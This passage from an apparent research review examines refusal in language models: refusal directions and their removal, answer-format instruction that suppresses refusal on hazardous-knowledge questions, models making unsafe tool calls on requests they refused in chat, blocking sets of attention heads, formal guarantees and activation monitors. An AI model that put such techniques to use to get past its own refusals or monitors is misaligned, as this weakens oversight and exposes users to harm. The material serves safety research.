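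If the direction account is right, the reading should predict which posts a model will refuse to discuss. It predicted refusals well in the two models that refused most often, with an AUC for explicit refusals of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC for refusals of any kind was 0.83 on one dataset and 0.49 on another. Each GPT-OSS-20B figure is based on only about 20 refusals, and a reading taken at the end of the prompt would also miss any refusal that results from the model's later reasoning.

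The researchers then removed the direction. They used the posts that each model had refused, together with a similar number that it had engaged with where possible. A language-model judge checked the replies for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. For comparison, they also gave the models a response protocol written with clinicians. These are the results on posts from Reddit, where the models with the protocol also received labels describing the post:

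| Model and condition | Explicit refusal | Reply names the suicide risk | At least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 19.7% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, direction removed | 0.5% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, clinicians' protocol | 0% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 18.6% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction removed | 0% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clinicians' protocol | 0% | 100% | 2.8% |

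Removing the direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals, as the account implies, but it did not produce appropriate replies. Across the two models and three datasets, the share of replies with a problem rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The models engaged more often and acknowledged the risk less often.

In Phi-4-mini, the protocol lowered the activation along the refusal direction, but this only partly explains why replies improved. When the researchers added that amount back, refusals of any kind rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies had a problem. Whether a model refuses is therefore at least partly separate from how well it responds, and a refusal direction mainly predicts whether it refuses. The judge's checklist does not measure whether real people would find the replies helpful.

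### Multiple-choice questions

The same question can also get a different response when only the answer format changes. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took 3,668 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge and wrote open-ended versions without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the open ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not they refused the open version.

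If the refusal direction tracks only dangerous subject matter, the cosine between it and the model's activation should be similar for open and multiple-choice versions of a question. If it tracks the decision to refuse, the cosine should fall along with refusal. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the cosine at layer 11 fell from 0.11–0.12 in that form to about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen, which had refused too few open questions to give a clear result.

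Epifantsev and colleagues traced most of the effect to the instruction on how to format the answer rather than to the options. On the questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction reduced the probability of a refusal opening from about 50% to about 5%. A description of refusal that mentions only the subject of a request would leave out this effect.

They also looked for attention heads that favour the answer letters, and argue that these heads suppress refusal. In Llama, removing the top ten raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers barely changed it. The heads do seem to compete with refusal, but they explain little of the drop. They are also in roughly layers 24 to 31, too late to have caused the lower reading at layer 11, so something earlier in the network must respond to the format.

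The measure of refusal is also limited, because Epifantsev and colleagues counted a multiple-choice reply as a refusal only if the most likely first token was not an answer letter. A model that gave a letter and then declined to explain would count as having answered.

### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies shows whether a direction predicts refusal better than a set of heads or a behavioural rule does. No published study seems to score all three on the same held-out prompts, though several cover part of the comparison.

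In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing prediction on a new kind of input. They gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat, then matching requests with software tools available, such as one for changing a student's grade. With tools, the models made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. A low reading along a harmful-minus-harmless direction predicted unsafe calls with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

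Chat refusal, a simple behavioural predictor of the same outcome, did much worse. Qwen3 14B made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and, by the same figures, on about 62% of those it had not. Across the five models, the published rates imply an AUC of only about 0.54 to 0.61 for this predictor. The comparison is uneven, however, because the direction gives a graded score on the tool prompt itself, while chat refusal is a yes-or-no result from a different version of the request.

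The reading predicted unsafe calls well, but changing it did not reliably prevent them. When Gupta and colleagues restored the reading to its chat level, 13% to 34% of unsafe calls became safe in four models and 90% did in Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the model made no call at all. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction raised refusal in chat, so it was not a refusal direction in the usual sense, although it still predicted unsafe calls.

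A fairer behavioural predictor would also give a graded score. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that a reply begins with "I can't", which predicted refusal in Llama 3.2 3B with an AUC of 0.764. That test used different prompts and predicted a different outcome, so its AUC cannot be compared with the figures from Gupta and colleagues.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared how well activation probes and a classifier that only counts words and short phrases recognise harmful requests. On new prompts from familiar datasets, the probes scored above 98% and the word counter 84% to 100%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes recognised 43% at best and in one case none. The paper does not report the word counter's score on these sets, so it may have done just as badly. Both the probes and the word counter also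 predicted whether a request was harmful, rather than whether the model would refuse it.

A direct comparison would use one model and four predictors, all fitted to the same labelled refusals:

| Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Direction | The activation along one vector at the last template token |
| Heads | The outputs of a fixed list of heads at the same token |
| Text | The wording of the request and the model's past refusals |
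| First word | The probability that the reply opens with a refusal |

Researchers would fix the vector, the list of heads and every cut-off before testing. They would then try all four predictors on other languages, other reasons for refusing, other answer formats and harmless requests that look dangerous. They would use AUC to measure how well each predictor ranks the new prompts, and accuracy at the original cut-off to check whether the predictor works without readjustment. They should report the results for wrongly refused harmless requests separately, because a predictor can do well overall and still miss all of them.

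The first-word score is a probability that anyone who can read a model's activations at the end of a prompt can usually read as well. A direction or a set of heads would therefore have to predict refusals better than this score to add anything to prediction. The text predictor needs no access to the model once trained, and it is the only one of the four that could forecast a refusal before the model has processed the request.

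## What can be guaranteed from each description

A predictor that works on several new kinds of prompt may still fail on the next one, so people who deploy a chat model may want a firmer guarantee. They could ask for three kinds. A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on how often the model fails to refuse harmful requests drawn from some distribution. A guarantee over a region of activations means that the model refuses whenever its activations stay within stated limits. A guarantee over inputs means that it refuses every request of a stated kind.

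### Limiting how often the model fails

If a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests drawn independently from one distribution, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that distribution is at most about 0.3%. A model with failure rate p would refuse all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. In general, n samples without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million samples without a failure.

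Researchers can compute this bound without looking inside the model, so it suits the dispositional account, which also leaves out the mechanism. But the bound holds only for the distribution they sampled, whereas attackers choose their requests and can reuse any disguise that works. The samples must also be independent, and 1,000 variants of one template count as far fewer than 1,000 separate requests. Llama 2 at least partly refused all 200 unsafe questions in *XSTest*. That would give a bound of about 1.5% if the questions were a random sample, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, so there is no distribution to which the bound applies.

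### Limiting what the rest of the network can do

Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds a threshold, and a description accounts for part of that score. Let m be the amount by which the described part exceeds the threshold, and let E be the most that everything else can lower the score. Then:

actual margin ≥ m − E

If m is 3 and E is 2, the margin is at least 1, so the model is guaranteed to refuse. If E is 4, the lower bound is −1, so the description does not prove that the model will refuse, though it may still do so every time. When the proof works, it covers every activation for which both numbers hold, including untested ones.

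With a direction, m is easy to measure but E is hard to bound. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a single direction leaves out 3,583. Suppose each of these can move the score by only 0.001. If some raise the score and others lower it at random, their total effect is typically about 0.06, which would hardly show in tests. If they all lower it, the total is 3.58, enough to cancel a margin of 3. Tests on ordinary prompts cover the first case, but a guarantee also has to allow for the second unless someone can prove that it never happens.

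The main problem with heads is redundancy, which can make refusal more reliable but also harder to prove. In the simplified model, ten heads can each add 0.7 to a starting level of 4, and the model refuses above about 6. Suppose at least three heads are active on every harmful request, but each head is inactive on some of them. The level is always at least 6.1, so the model always refuses. Yet a proof that bounds each head separately fails, because each head's guaranteed contribution is zero and the guaranteed total is therefore only 4. A proof about a fixed list of three heads fails for the same reason. A successful proof would have to show that whenever some heads are inactive, enough others are active.

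### Covering every input

A guarantee over inputs also requires showing that every request of the stated kind keeps the activations inside the region. If one harmful request can be followed by any ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible endings. Nobody can run them all, so a proof has to cover large groups of them at once.

Someone also has to define the kind of request precisely. There is no formal test for whether a string of tokens is harmful, so "harmful requests" is too vague. The definition could be a list of requests with a set of permitted changes, but that would leave out every harmful request that nobody thought to include.

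### Proofs built from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs of its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They found that the head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, then copied what it attended to.

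The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Wherever the explanation left something out, they assumed the values that would hurt accuracy most, which is how E works in the calculation above. These are four of their 102 proof strategies:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
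| Split the network into its separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use rougher approximations as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy saves so much work because Gross and colleagues proved that they could check only sequences with at most three different numbers and infer the rest. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, although the details of a proof mattered too. One trick raised the third strategy's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. Two parts of the network depended on the same quantity. Without the trick, the proof assumed the worst value of that quantity for each part separately, even when the two values could not occur together.

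For some proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter in models that fitted the explanation better, so the bound can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers found by other methods.

The obstacle for larger models is how errors combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would interact, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to be useful. That network had one layer and no MLPs, while Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with MLPs. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up, and they suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

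### Why a full trace explains so little

Running the model on every input gives the best bound in the table and requires no understanding of how the model works. The same approach works for refusal on a short list of requests. If a model always picks the most likely next token, researchers can prove how it replies to 200 requests by running it on them and recording every operation.

Such a trace accurately records everything the network did, but it doesn't separate the operations that mattered from the billions that didn't, and it gives no reason to expect a refusal on request 201. Gross and colleagues measured this lack of understanding by counting the free parameters that a proof leaves to be filled in by observation. Running every input left about a billion, compared with about 16,000 for the second strategy. An explanation helps with guarantees to the extent that one piece of reasoning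 covers many inputs.

### Circuits with certificates

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits that provably match a network over a continuous region of inputs. They joined the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then used a verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

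The usual approach is to check a circuit on sampled inputs. In tests on small image-recognition networks, many circuits found this way exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region. Only 46.5% stayed within it throughout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 9.5% did on TaxiNet, a set of images from a real aviation task. All the certified circuits stayed within it, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 they had about 19 filters instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

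Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the parts left out. The certificate covers every value those parts can take on inputs in the region, not only zero or their average. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or their average passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

The first certificate supplies the bound δ that the refusal calculation lacks. If a circuit alone gave a refusal margin of at least 3 throughout a region, and its score stayed within δ = 2 of the full network's, the network would refuse throughout that region. Both conditions are necessary, because a circuit can match a model that answers harmful requests. The experiments on refusal directions and heads have so far produced no such δ for a chat model. Current verifiers work only on small networks, and the regions here consist of slight changes to pixel values, whereas a prompt changes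 by whole tokens.

### The cost of finding a small circuit

Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but proving that a circuit is as small as possible can be very expensive. Hadad and colleagues show why with a network that combines its parts by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit consists of three parts that hold x₂, x₁ and x₁:

x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁ = x₂

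The circuit looks minimal because removing any one part changes the output, but both copies of x₁ can be removed together without changing it, since they cancel. A search that removes one component at a time, like the one Siu and colleagues used for refusal, can therefore stop before reaching a minimal circuit.

The number of checks depends on how strong a claim researchers want to make. In 2025, Federico Adolfi and colleagues proposed a binary search that finds a circuit with at least one part it needs in order to work. For a model with 1,024 heads, this takes roughly 10 checks. Making sure that no single head can be removed can take about a million checks, and trying every set of heads would take about 10³⁰⁸. Even a million is far too many if each check is a proof.

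Hadad and colleagues found a shortcut to the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose loss breaks every circuit. In the ten-head model, any three heads suffice for refusal, so any eight form a blocking set, since removing them leaves only two. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one head with every blocking set, which here is any three heads. The blocking sets may be more useful for safety, because they show how many heads someone would have to disable to stop refusal.

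The shortcut works only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary refusal tests do not guarantee this, because some heads, such as one in OLMo-3, push the model away from refusing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined certificate, which covers both the inputs and the left-out parts, does guarantee it under certain conditions on the regions.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a related result about inputs rather than internal parts. Given a compact program that makes a decision, checking that one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. A single pair of cases that differ only in that input but need different decisions shows that the input matters. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can confirm in general that no such pair exists. Similarly, one successful jailbreak disproves the claim that a model can't be jailbroken, but thousands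 of failed attempts can't prove it.

A result that holds on a sample of inputs may not hold on all of them. In an example from Simas, a digit classifier read images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could establish this for every input because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into groups with one prediction each, so it was enough to compare groups. Transformers don't come with such a convenient structure, and finding one would be part of explaining them.

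### Allowing for a different mix of inputs

Considering a set of distributions is a compromise between one distribution and all possible inputs. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) look for a high-level causal model that continues to match a detailed one when background conditions change. They start from data collected under one set of conditions, consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the data's distribution, and choose the translation between the models with the smallest worst-case error. For each distribution, they average the error over interventions.

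Suppose a description of a refusal mechanism gives the wrong result on 1% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones. If 10% of requests are disguised, its average error is 4.9%. If that share could rise to 30%, the worst average error is 12.7%, and someone relying on the description should plan for that figure.

This guarantee is stronger than a bound for a single distribution, but it allows failures on individual inputs. It covers new attacks only if they fall within the chosen distance. The method of Felekis and colleagues assumes linear translations and causal models in which independent noise is added to each variable. Researchers would have to show that a transformer fits those assumptions, or extend the method, before applying it to refusal.

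### Guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the search for a circuit. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear consistently across runs.

With the default settings for images, each run deletes each example with a probability of 60%, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs. Replacing one example affects only the 40% of runs that keep it, so the component would still appear in a majority of runs (more than 55%). Replacing two could affect 64% of runs, and the component might then lose its majority. The guarantee therefore covers one replaced example, with 99.9% confidence. Larger datasets allowed guarantees against up to 59 replaced examples.

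The method also works on GPT-2 Small, a language model. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was equally accurate. But Anani and colleagues guarantee which components belong to the circuit, not what the model will do. Their guarantee might not have helped with Tan's eight heads, for example, because all the original prompts followed one template. The same heads could have appeared in every run and still failed on requests in another form.

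### Circuit evidence in an audit

Auditors also worry about whether two competent analysts would report the same circuit. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits could serve as evidence. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) simulated such a filing in August 2026, using GPT-2 Small and the same name task.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, how components are ablated and the measure of success. Every option came from published software. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

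Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers was responsible, and the next, from 28.5%, was that a sparse mechanism in the late layers was. Mahale proposes that, even on the most lenient standard, a statement should be filed only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, far more than agreed on any statement here.

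The 73.2% probably overstates the disagreement about location, because the statements being compared also included circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they named, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time by the same measure, so the real ones did contain some information. The pool was also skewed, because one of the four measures of success produced over half of the surviving circuits. Even so, an auditor could hardly rely on a finding that changes in more than a quarter of comparisons.

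The circuits differed in behaviour as well as structure. The median pair shared 4% of their edges, and knowing whether one circuit got an example right was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

The choice of success measure affected the disagreement in this study most, and changing the random sample of prompts hardly affected it. A certificate like that of Anani and colleagues covers changes to the prompts but holds the rest of the analysis fixed, so it would not cover disagreement caused by the choice of success measure.

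The study covers one small model and one task unrelated to refusal, and it does not test directions. The two very different WildGuard vectors in Gemma suggest that directions may have a similar problem. An auditor who receives a refusal direction should ask for the results from other reasonable choices of prompts, layer and token position, as well as the vector that worked best.

### Monitors without guarantees

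Developers have to protect their models before proofs of this kind become possible. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining networks by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors.

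A monitor can reduce risk as a second layer even without a guarantee. If a model fails to refuse 0.3% of harmful requests and a monitor misses one in five of those failures, 0.06% get past both. The monitor's miss rate is hard to measure, though. If the model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, there are no failures to try the monitor on. Researchers can produce failures with jailbreaks or by altering activations, but the monitor's miss rate on those may differ from its miss rate on failures that occur in use.
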